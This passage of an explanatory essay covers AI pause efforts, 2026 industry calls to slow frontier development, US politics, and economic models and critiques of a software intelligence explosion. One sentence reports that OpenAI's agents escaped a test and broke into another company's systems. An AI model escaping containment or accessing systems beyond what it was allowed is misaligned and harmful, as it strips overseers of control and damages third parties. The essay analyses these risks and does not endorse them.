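No leading laboratory announced that it would comply with the letter's call for a pause. Google said in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, whose largest version probably took more compute than GPT-4. Musk had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter came out. Altman did say in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he criticised the letter and didn't present this as a response to it. A count of training runs could therefore easily overstate the letter's effect.

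The letter did help make AI risk a political subject, and governments held a summit on it in Britain that November. The institute later organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Over 50,000 people signed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

#### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, the people who build AI took the lead in asking for a way to slow it. On its first day, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed by 1,134 employees of leading AI companies (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the count had passed 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's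 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

Their request was more modest than the one in 2023. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately, arguing that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to do so alone and that nobody yet has the means to slow all of them together.

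Some companies have since acted alone anyway. In November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Earlier that month Pachocki had proposed that all developers agree not to cross certain limits until they could monitor AI better. Altman backed the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), but it remains a proposal.

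Anthropic's announcement is public, but outsiders have little way to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training begins. It also points out that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so there probably was some delay.

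The effect on timelines may still be tiny. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later.

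Public pressure may have influenced these decisions, but that is hard to show. In July OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. An incident like that could make the public more worried and the laboratories more careful, without either causing the other. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard of safety.

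Caution needn't drive investors away either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that a stock index was adding the company that day, which would have raised demand for the shares, so we can't tell how much of the rise the essay caused. But a company with a reputation for safety can clearly still raise a great deal of money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can persuade others to copy its safety practices, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

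#### Voters and Congress

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

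Legislators have responded with proposals. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers to get federal permits for advanced work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus on AI safety, and that one Democrat is adding rules on recursive self-improvement to an existing bill. But in early December AP found no consensus on what a final law should contain, and President Trump opposes measures that could hold the industry back. The accord he signed with the heads of six technology companies in September is voluntary.

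Local voters have passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. The measures could directly limit the supply of computing power, although a developer who can't build in one place may be able to build in another. Many of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than superintelligence.

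## When would automated AI research accelerate itself?

Money, attention and politics mostly affect how soon AI systems can take over AI research. After that, progress keeps speeding up only if each improvement increases research effort enough to offset the loss of the easy ideas it used up. The Jones equation expresses this condition mathematically, and researchers have tried to estimate from past data which effect is larger.

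### The condition for acceleration

In the Jones equation, the growth rate of software quality A is δ × L^λ ÷ A^β, where L is the number of researchers, λ measures how useful parallel work is and β measures how much harder ideas get to find. While people do the research, L depends on hiring and training. Suppose instead that AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so L is proportional to A:

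L = k × A

Here k is the number of automated researchers that the chips could run when A is 1. Substituting this into the equation gives:

Growth rate of A = δ × (kA)^λ ÷ A^β = δ × k^λ × A^(λ − β)

When A doubles, the workforce doubles too, which multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. But the next proportional improvement is 2^β times as hard. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means that r = λ ÷ β is above 1. Some economists, including Whitfill and Wu (2025) in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write φ (phi) for 1 − β, so the condition becomes φ + λ > 1.

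In this model, the number of chips affects k but not r. Doubling the number of chips would make progress 2^λ times as fast at every level of A, but it wouldn't turn a slowing process into an accelerating one. Buying chips could do that only if the stock kept growing.

### What happens on either side of the threshold

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the condition with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware can therefore run two researchers. The next doubling takes them three months if it requires six papers, but only a month and a half if it requires three.

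The table continues both cases and adds one in which the number of papers doubles each time.

| Papers needed, compared with the last doubling | r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many | 0.63 | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 6.8 months |
| 2 times as many | 1 | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 1.5 times as many | 1.71 | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months | 0.8 months |

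Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. With r at 1, the growing workforce exactly offsets this and the software improves exponentially. With r at 1.71, the doubling times shrink so fast that they add up to eight months, when the model reaches a mathematical singularity.

Eth and Davidson don't think real progress would go on like that. There must be some limit to what software can do on a fixed amount of hardware, and r would fall below 1 before software reached it. But they see no good reason to expect the limit to be just above the level of the first systems that can do AI research. They point out that humans were the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and are presumably not the cleverest possible.

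They call the top row a "fizzle", but it's much milder than Yudkowsky's fizzle, which is more or less over after one round. With r below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the doublings never stop. How fast progress is along the way depends on how fast it starts.

### How many automated researchers would there be?

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the first automated workforce from the amount of text that AI systems can produce. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that is a researcher's day of work, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands.

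The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems, which could easily be wrong at first. Eth and Davidson suggest that the earliest such systems might have to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. The token count is also a weak basis for the estimate, because it measures how much text the models produced in eight hours, not how much they would have had to produce to do an expert's job. A company that used all its capacity for research would also have none left for its customers.

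*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts from a different workforce, with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Together they would do as much thinking as 900,000 such researchers at human speed, but they would make faster progress because a smaller group duplicates less work. With λ at 0.5, their progress would be about 5.5 times as fast.

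A LessWrong reader of the same paper complained that some of its inputs were guesses by five employees of AI laboratories, and worried that the formal presentation would make its forecasts look better founded than they were. The workforce estimates deserve similar caution. In all of them, the first automated workforce is larger than the present human one, but the estimates of how much larger differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

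#### A large speed-up with r below 1

When such a workforce replaces a few thousand people, progress jumps to a higher speed whatever the value of r. Eth and Davidson guess that software efficiency, which they think doubled about every six months when they wrote, would then double every month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings would still improve software about thirtyfold in about ten months. They think the best AI systems now improve roughly that fast with the help of more and better chips, but these gains would come after AI could already replace AI researchers.

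Suppose instead that automation multiplies the effective number of researchers by 100, λ is 0.5 and r is again 0.7. Progress immediately becomes ten times as fast, since the square root of 100 is 10, and then gradually slows. If software efficiency had been doubling every 4.5 months, progress that would have taken two years at the old pace would take less than four months, and the first year would bring about four years' worth.

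This fits Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion because it compresses years of advances into months, even though the process slows from the first day. So an r below 1 would rule out self-sustaining acceleration but wouldn't guarantee a gradual transition.

### What past data suggest about r

The simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of a technology divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it, since that ratio equals λ ÷ β on Jones's steady path. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production* and describe statistical methods that make more use of the ups and downs in the data.

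Eth and Davidson apply the naive method to computer algorithms in general. The median class of algorithms became about 28 per cent more efficient a year on problems with large datasets, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. That makes r about 4, though they advise readers not to put much weight on this estimate.

For AI and related fields, they rely on Epoch AI's estimates, in which the number of researchers in a field stands for research effort. In image recognition, the compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The median estimate of r is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4 from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The central estimates elsewhere are:

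- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of planning and scheduling
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error
- 3.5 for programs that solve a common kind of logic problem

Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures by judgement. Developers also improve AI systems after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning them or giving them tools, which might double r. Systems gain abilities that measures of efficiency leave out, which might double r again. Eth and Davidson's best guess is 1 to 4, which they cut to 0.5 to 2 because a software intelligence explosion would lack the growth in chips that past researchers had. The adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.4 and the threshold, so the conclusion that an explosion is plausible depends on these adjustments as much as on the data.

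#### Papers as a measure of research effort

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They counted the papers published in each field every year and compared the growth in that number with estimates of how fast training had become more efficient. For language models, they counted papers that the database OpenAlex lists under both natural language processing and deep learning. Counting papers accounts for some researchers producing more than others.

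Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is for language models. Chan and colleagues give 90 per cent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and, for language models, 1.07 to 3.21. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1. Language models are also the most relevant of the three, because the systems that now help with AI research are built on them.

But these numbers are based on less data than their decimal places suggest. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, not yearly figures. They therefore had to assume that progress was steady and combine the data with prior assumptions about which values of λ and β were likely.

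#### OpenAI's staff and chips

Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort directly, from OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, to match how they thought the company divided its research budget. Over those years, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training compute that language models needed for the same performance fell about threefold a year.

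With those weights, research effort grew slightly faster than software efficiency, and r is about 0.96. If we count only staff, r is about 1.3. The same company in the same years can therefore be above or below the threshold of 1, depending on whether compute counts as research effort. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute is as important as the weights imply and its supply stops growing, all their estimates should be cut to a third, which puts every one below 1.

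### Ten times faster in 17 months?

Chan and colleagues use the paper-based estimates to work out how quickly fully automated research could accelerate. Averaging the central values for the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The rest of their calculation is short:

1. The growth rate of A is proportional to A^(1.40 − 1.01), or A^0.39.
2. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long.
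3. The growth rate is ten times its starting value after log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how fast training efficiency doubles now through better software alone.
5. Nine doublings then take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

By then, five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does today, and the software would be about 500 times as efficient as at the start. The first three doublings would take over ten of the 17 months, while the last three would take about two.

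If we continue the series, the model reaches infinity after 19 months, less than two months after the ninth doubling. Chan and colleagues say this can't happen, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The calculation assumes that r stays at 1.39 and that nothing else slows progress, and it becomes less believable with each doubling.

The result also depends on how long the first doubling takes. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 2.5-fold progress a year implies a doubling time of about nine months. If the first doubling takes that long, progress would take nearly three years to become ten times as fast. But the calculation starts at today's pace, so it leaves out the jump that would come from replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of automated ones.

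#### The trouble with a lambda of 1.40

A λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. This conflicts with the usual view that duplicated work puts λ below 1. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of other fields that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. At 1.40, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with Eth and Davidson's guess that millions of automated researchers would speed up progress three- to sixfold.

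Capping λ at 1 while keeping β at 1.01 would give an r of 0.99, turning an explosion into very slightly slowing growth. This illustrates how close the numbers are to the threshold, but it isn't a proper correction, because the values of λ and β come from the same data, as with chips. If researchers had assumed from the start that λ was 1, they would probably have found a lower β as well.

Ho and Whitfill themselves call a λ above 1 unrealistic. They say there isn't enough data to estimate each of the two exponents well on its own, and hope their ratio is more reliable.

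Even if the ratio is right, λ still affects the speed of the explosion, because the growth rate depends on the difference between λ and β. The table repeats Chan and colleagues' calculation with other values, keeping the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
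| 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | 44 months |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 101% | Never |

If r is 1.39 but half of all extra effort is wasted in the sense of the third row, the acceleration still happens but takes nearly four years to reach the same point. Forecasters who quote only r leave out how long the acceleration would take, which matters a great deal to anyone who has to prepare for it.

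### Why the estimates could be wrong

#### Compute grew at the same time

AI researchers had more computing power every year in the period these estimates cover. They could run more experiments and try methods that would have been useless on smaller machines. The transformer, for example, is much better than earlier designs when trained with a lot of compute, but only a little better with less. An estimate that compares software progress with the number of papers attributes all such gains to the researchers. Chan and colleagues think this makes r look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips.

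Eth and Davidson add that each new scale of hardware may have had its own easy discoveries, which nobody had looked for because nobody could use them yet. If hardware stopped growing, researchers would have to keep searching at a scale where they had already found the easiest improvements. But with more efficient software, experiments need less compute, and AI researchers might learn more from each one.

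#### Papers are a poor measure of labour

Chan and colleagues say Ho and Whitfill's measure counts authors, but Ho and Whitfill say they counted papers. Either count misses useful work in neighbouring fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a neural network, and researchers took much of the inspiration for them from computer vision. Including all vision papers would count too much, since most are unrelated to language models.

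The choice of effort measure can raise or lower r. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field, a narrow measure of effort often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from almost nothing. For the same progress, faster growth in effort means a lower r. Ho and Whitfill think this may have happened with their OpenAI figures. Universities have probably added people and chips more slowly than AI companies, so including them would raise r.

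A good measure of research effort should at least predict progress better than the assumption that effort makes no difference (λ = 0). Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure does so by a significant margin. This is more likely because the records are too short, too noisy or too loosely related to what researchers contribute than because researchers contribute nothing.

#### Training efficiency isn't the number of researchers

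The derivation relied on the assumption that doubling A doubles the automated workforce, which is exactly right if A measures how efficiently developers can *run* an AI system. But the estimates of r use *training* efficiency. If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train the same system with half the compute. Running the finished system still takes as much compute as before, so the same chips can't run more copies.

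The developer could instead use the savings to train a more capable system. Chan and colleagues then need to assume that doubling training efficiency produces systems equivalent to twice as many researchers, which they admit is questionable. More generally, if effective labour grows in proportion to A^c, the condition for acceleration becomes c × r > 1. With r at 1.39, c must be above 0.72, which means that each doubling of training efficiency would have to be equivalent to adding at least 65 per cent more researchers.

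Nobody knows whether it is. The value could be lower, because a more capable system is often larger and costs more to run. It could also be much higher, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not manage what one brilliant researcher can. The cost of running AI systems may also be falling faster than the cost of training them. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, although cheaper hardware explains part of that.

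Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates efficiency from capability. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and assumes instead that AI systems can do only some research tasks at any time. Better efficiency provides more labour for those tasks, while better capability lets the systems do new ones.

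An explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improved, people would still be the bottleneck on the remaining tasks, and if only capability improved, the same chips would be spread over more and more work. Tadepalli defines a return for each that serves the same role as r and must be above 1, and assumes that λ is at most 1.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
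|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

When the uncertain inputs were drawn at random, 49 per cent of simulations produced a software intelligence explosion. The most important unknown was how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. This estimate uses better assumptions about λ and about the difference between having many researchers and having good ones, and it is closer to the threshold than the paper-based estimates were. But Tadepalli also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so 49 per cent isn't the overall probability of an explosion.

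Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data and should run experiments instead. For example, a laboratory could randomly assign its researchers different compute budgets and measure how much each group improved its software. This would show directly how much progress people can make without more chips. However, some of the experiments would need as much compute as a frontier training run, which only a few companies could afford.

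#### Would an earlier start change r?

Eth and Davidson argue that an intelligence explosion is more likely if AI systems take over research soon, because r will have had less time to fall towards its eventual limit. If so, hastening automation might also make the progress that follows faster.

The effect of hastening automated AI research depends on how people hasten it. If they buy more chips, AI systems may become good enough to do the research while many software improvements are still left to find. If they hire more researchers, those researchers will discover the same algorithms a few years sooner, but they will have used up the same easy ideas by the time AI systems take over the research. Automated research would start earlier, but r would be no higher.

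## Are the growth assumptions too strong?

Estimates of r describe the strength of the feedback in the recent past. For an intelligence explosion, the feedback would also have to stay strong while AI improved far beyond anything in the data. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks there is little reason to expect that. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that defenders of the hypothesis make very strong assumptions about growth and don't justify them.

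### What Thorstad is attacking

Thorstad's "singularity hypothesis" uses "singularity" in the futurist sense and has three parts: artificial agents become able to improve their own general intelligence, their intelligence then grows at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and the growth continues until it causes a break in human history. Under the hypothesis, machines are by then several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people and largely control what happens to us.

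He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he doubts the claims about what happens next. If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most defenders therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence is a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and infinite after 18.

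People who predict an intelligence explosion may be making any of three claims:

- **Growth to infinity.** Intelligence follows a hyperbolic curve all the way, which is a mathematical singularity.
- **A rise by orders of magnitude.** Machines become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people before progress levels off.
- **A few years of much faster progress.** AI research goes perhaps ten times as fast as it does now, and then slows down.

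Thorstad is attacking the claim of growth by orders of magnitude, though some of the models he criticises go to infinity. He sets aside weaker claims about the economy in a footnote, calling them highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means improbable before we consider the arguments for it, and he thinks sustained hyperbolic growth qualifies, because rapid growth usually ends. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model of population growth predicted an infinite population by 2026. There are now a little over 8 billion people, and the projection Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion.

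A reader of Harris's summary of the paper replied that accelerating growth isn't extraordinary, because some analyses find that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad called a similar claim "deeply misleading". He said the fastest sustained growth ever observed is exponential, meaning growth at a constant percentage rate.

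Growth rates rose over the centuries, whether smoothly or in a few jumps, but they haven't kept rising in recent decades. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a common explanation. Better technology used to support a larger population, and more people had more ideas, which improved technology further. That loop weakened when population growth slowed in richer countries. AI systems that could do people's work might restore it, because an economy can build more of them. The historical record therefore makes an explosion less surprising if AI can replace human labour, but it doesn't show whether AI can.

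The burden of proof also limits what Thorstad can conclude. Thorstad (2022), a working paper with the same title, called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", whereas the published version calls them "undersupported". "Undersupported" fits the argument better, since a claim that nobody has properly defended could still be true. Yet the published paper also says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, which is a much stronger claim than a lack of support can justify.

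### Ideas getting harder to find

Thorstad's next reason is the falling productivity of research. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad also cites the falling productivity of chip research.

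He thinks artificial researchers would face this problem too. They might remember more and learn faster than people, but they would still find the easy discoveries first. He accepts that this may not matter much for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. But over many cycles of self-improvement, even a slow rise in difficulty would become very large.

The reply is that research effort would compound too, because more efficient software lets the same chips run proportionately more automated researchers. An explosion would continue if AI research got harder as slowly as chip research has. After 20 doublings of software efficiency, the next improvement would be about 16 times as hard, but there would be a million times as many researchers. The explosion would stop if AI research got harder as quickly as corn research has, because a single doubling would make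 the next one about 14 times as hard and only double the number of researchers.

Thorstad's examples don't show that difficulty would rise faster than the effort available from AI. In those examples, the extra effort had to come from people, such as agricultural scientists, who can't be copied as AI systems can.

### Hyperbolic growth despite diminishing returns

Growth can accelerate even when r is well below 1 if the stock of machines is free to grow. Erdil and Besiroglu show this with a standard economic model in which AI can do the work that people do. Workers are then one more kind of equipment that a richer economy can build, so economists would call labour "accumulable". Output is:

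Y = A × K^α

Here A is technology and K is capital, including the computers that run AI workers. The exponent α (alpha), which they write as β, measures how much output rises with capital. Technology improves according to the Jones equation, with research investment in place of the number of researchers. The argument then has three steps:

1. At any given rate of progress, twice as much research investment supports a level of A that is 2^r times as high.
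2. Twice as much capital multiplies output by 2^α.
3. Doubling both therefore multiplies output by 2^(r + α). If r + α is above 1, output more than doubles. The economy can then reinvest more than twice as much, and growth speeds up.

For the whole American economy, they take r to be 0.32, based on Bloom and colleagues' work. If copying every factory and every AI worker would double output, α is 1, and doubling investment makes output about 2.5 times as large. Growth is hyperbolic as long as α is above 0.68. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for software alone, which is that r must be above 1, but growth would also have to wait for people or machines to build the extra equipment.

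Another of their models leaves out technological progress. About $15,000 of hardware could do as many calculations a year as a human brain, according to one best guess of how many the brain does. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, an economy that invested at least 20 per cent of its output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year. But the growth rate would settle at a constant value instead of continuing to rise.

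#### Does this answer Thorstad?

When a reader raised Erdil and Besiroglu's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle. Anyone can overcome them in a model by assuming stronger growth elsewhere, he said, and he was asking for good reasons to make such assumptions. His paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one, and he said economists were mostly sceptical of an economic singularity. He also distinguished *accelerated* growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, from *accelerating* growth, whose rate keeps rising.

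The economic model answers the argument that rising difficulty, compounded for long enough, must slow growth. Thorstad uses Bloom and colleagues' estimates as evidence against an explosion, while Erdil and Besiroglu use the same body of work to derive hyperbolic growth. We can't settle the matter with these estimates until we know what else is growing. Thorstad's distinction between accelerated and accelerating growth is good, and it applies to the model without technological progress. But in his paper he counts prolonged exponential growth as one form the singularity could take, so he was arguing against a narrower claim on the forum than in the paper.

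Elsewhere the reply assumes what he disputes. Its model lets AI replace people in every task, which rules out one of the main bottlenecks, essential tasks that still need people. The model also describes output, not intelligence. A world with a thousand times as many AI workers might produce vastly more without containing any agent a thousand times as intelligent as a person. A reader of Harris's summary thought that this difference mattered little in practice, because orders of magnitude more intellectual *labour* would already transform the world. That may be true, but it doesn't show that any agent would become vastly more intelligent than people.

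Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth (at least 30 per cent a year) by 2100 at about even. They caution that predictions like theirs use economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them, and that regulation or shortages of land and energy could hold growth back.

### Bottlenecks

A process that depends on many parts can slow down because one of them does. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If we can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the remaining tenth, the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast. Speeding up the nine-tenths by a factor of 100 makes the whole about 9.2 times as fast, and further effort on that part gains almost nothing.

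He suggests that bottlenecks could appear in both software and hardware. Computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time, so there may not be much left to improve. Better hardware needs mines, factories and energy, and people can't make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Yudkowsky's answer to bottlenecks comes from *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in response to another critic, the AI researcher François Chollet. He argues that intelligent agents look for ways around a bottleneck and often find them, which is why the world economy didn't stop growing when it ran short of some medieval necessity. This is a fair point about bottlenecks in general, but finding a way around one takes time, and the disagreement is largely about time.

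The software example looks weak now, because the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen so much that the methods of 2019 must have been far from their limit. The hardware example is stronger, but it applies directly only to explosions that need more or better chips, not to one driven by software on a fixed stock of chips. The algorithm in Thorstad's example also still becomes almost ten times as fast, which is a large gain even if it falls far short of a thousandfold speed-up.

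The time experiments take could also be a bottleneck. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses. Luuk defines an agent's intelligence as the chance that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one, and every agent needs the same time to run a test. An agent that picks the best one 90 per cent of the time can therefore be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10 per cent of the time, and in the simulations it was between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis took 902 units of time with slow, physical tests, compared with 9.4 with quick, digital ones.

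The ninefold ceiling follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence as how often an agent chooses correctly, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. Agents in the model also cannot invent a quicker test or learn more from the same one. The result is more convincing for drug development, where tests on patients take years, than for AI research, which is mostly digital. Luuk accepts that bottlenecks are weaker in purely digital fields.

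### Physical limits

Thorstad uses the decline of Moore's law to illustrate physical limits. Packing more transistors into the same area takes more energy and risks overheating the chip, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He expects any other way of improving AI to meet similar limits eventually.

Thorstad doesn't say how far away the physical limits on growth are. Without an estimate, these limits rule out infinite growth but are little help in judging whether AI could become a thousand times as capable as a person. MIRI calls the usual mistake about such limits "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova's heat is finite, but nobody could survive it. Human brains run on about 20 watts, so physics clearly allows human-level intelligence on very little power.

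### Does intelligence keep pace with its inputs?

Thorstad's most interesting reason is perhaps that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reserves. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he doubts many readers will believe.

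Linear growth in performance despite faster chips is a good objection to treating faster chips as smarter machines. But whether the growth was linear depends on how we measure performance. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of beating the same opponent. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating and exponentially in odds, and neither scale is the true measure of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* raises the more basic problem that predictions of an explosion sometimes assume we can rank all intelligent beings on a single scale.

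Thorstad challenges his opponents to supply a measure that has risen exponentially. Software efficiency may qualify, since it has risen by a roughly constant factor each year. He could fairly reply that doing the same thing with less computation isn't the same as being more intelligent. But the forecast wouldn't need a scale of intelligence if we knew how much more *research* a better system gets done. A reader of Harris's summary suggested basing the argument on the falling price of a researcher's year of work, which people can in principle measure.

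### Chalmers and the example of Turing

Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by observing that small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. Thorstad calls this the "observational argument". Chalmers suggests that Turing's abilities were not so far above the average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance.

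Thorstad has two objections. The first is that Turing's work is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is a poor guide to what happens after many cycles of improvement. The second is that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. If we consider only design ability, it isn't clear that Turing's machines had any, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

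Both objections seem right, but defenders have more than one example to draw on. Yudkowsky argues from the evolution of human ancestors, whose brains grew over millions of years even though large brains have disadvantages. He infers in MIRI's reply that each addition to brain size brought larger benefits than the last. That evidence covers a long stretch of the curve, but it stops at the human level and concerns survival, not the design of better minds. The estimates of r from recent AI research are more relevant than the examples of Turing and our ancestors, although they don't extend beyond the present.

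### Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance

Bostrom expected recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, to stay low for long enough to allow an intelligence explosion. Thorstad examines five of his reasons and accepts that three describe things that could well happen: programmers could quickly improve the first emulation of a human brain, an AI system could learn from a larger library, and its owners could run it on more hardware. Thorstad thinks these would help for a while, but that Bostrom gives no reason to expect enough improvement to produce superintelligence. For example, humanity already has access to the whole Library of Congress, and our gains from it have been limited.

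The other two reasons are that a single insight might produce superintelligence, and that a system might improve itself rapidly once its general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad replies that both are possible, but that proposing them merely restates the hope that an explosion will occur. Current practice gives some support to gradual improvement from data and hardware, and much less to a single leap.

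#### A dispute about the past

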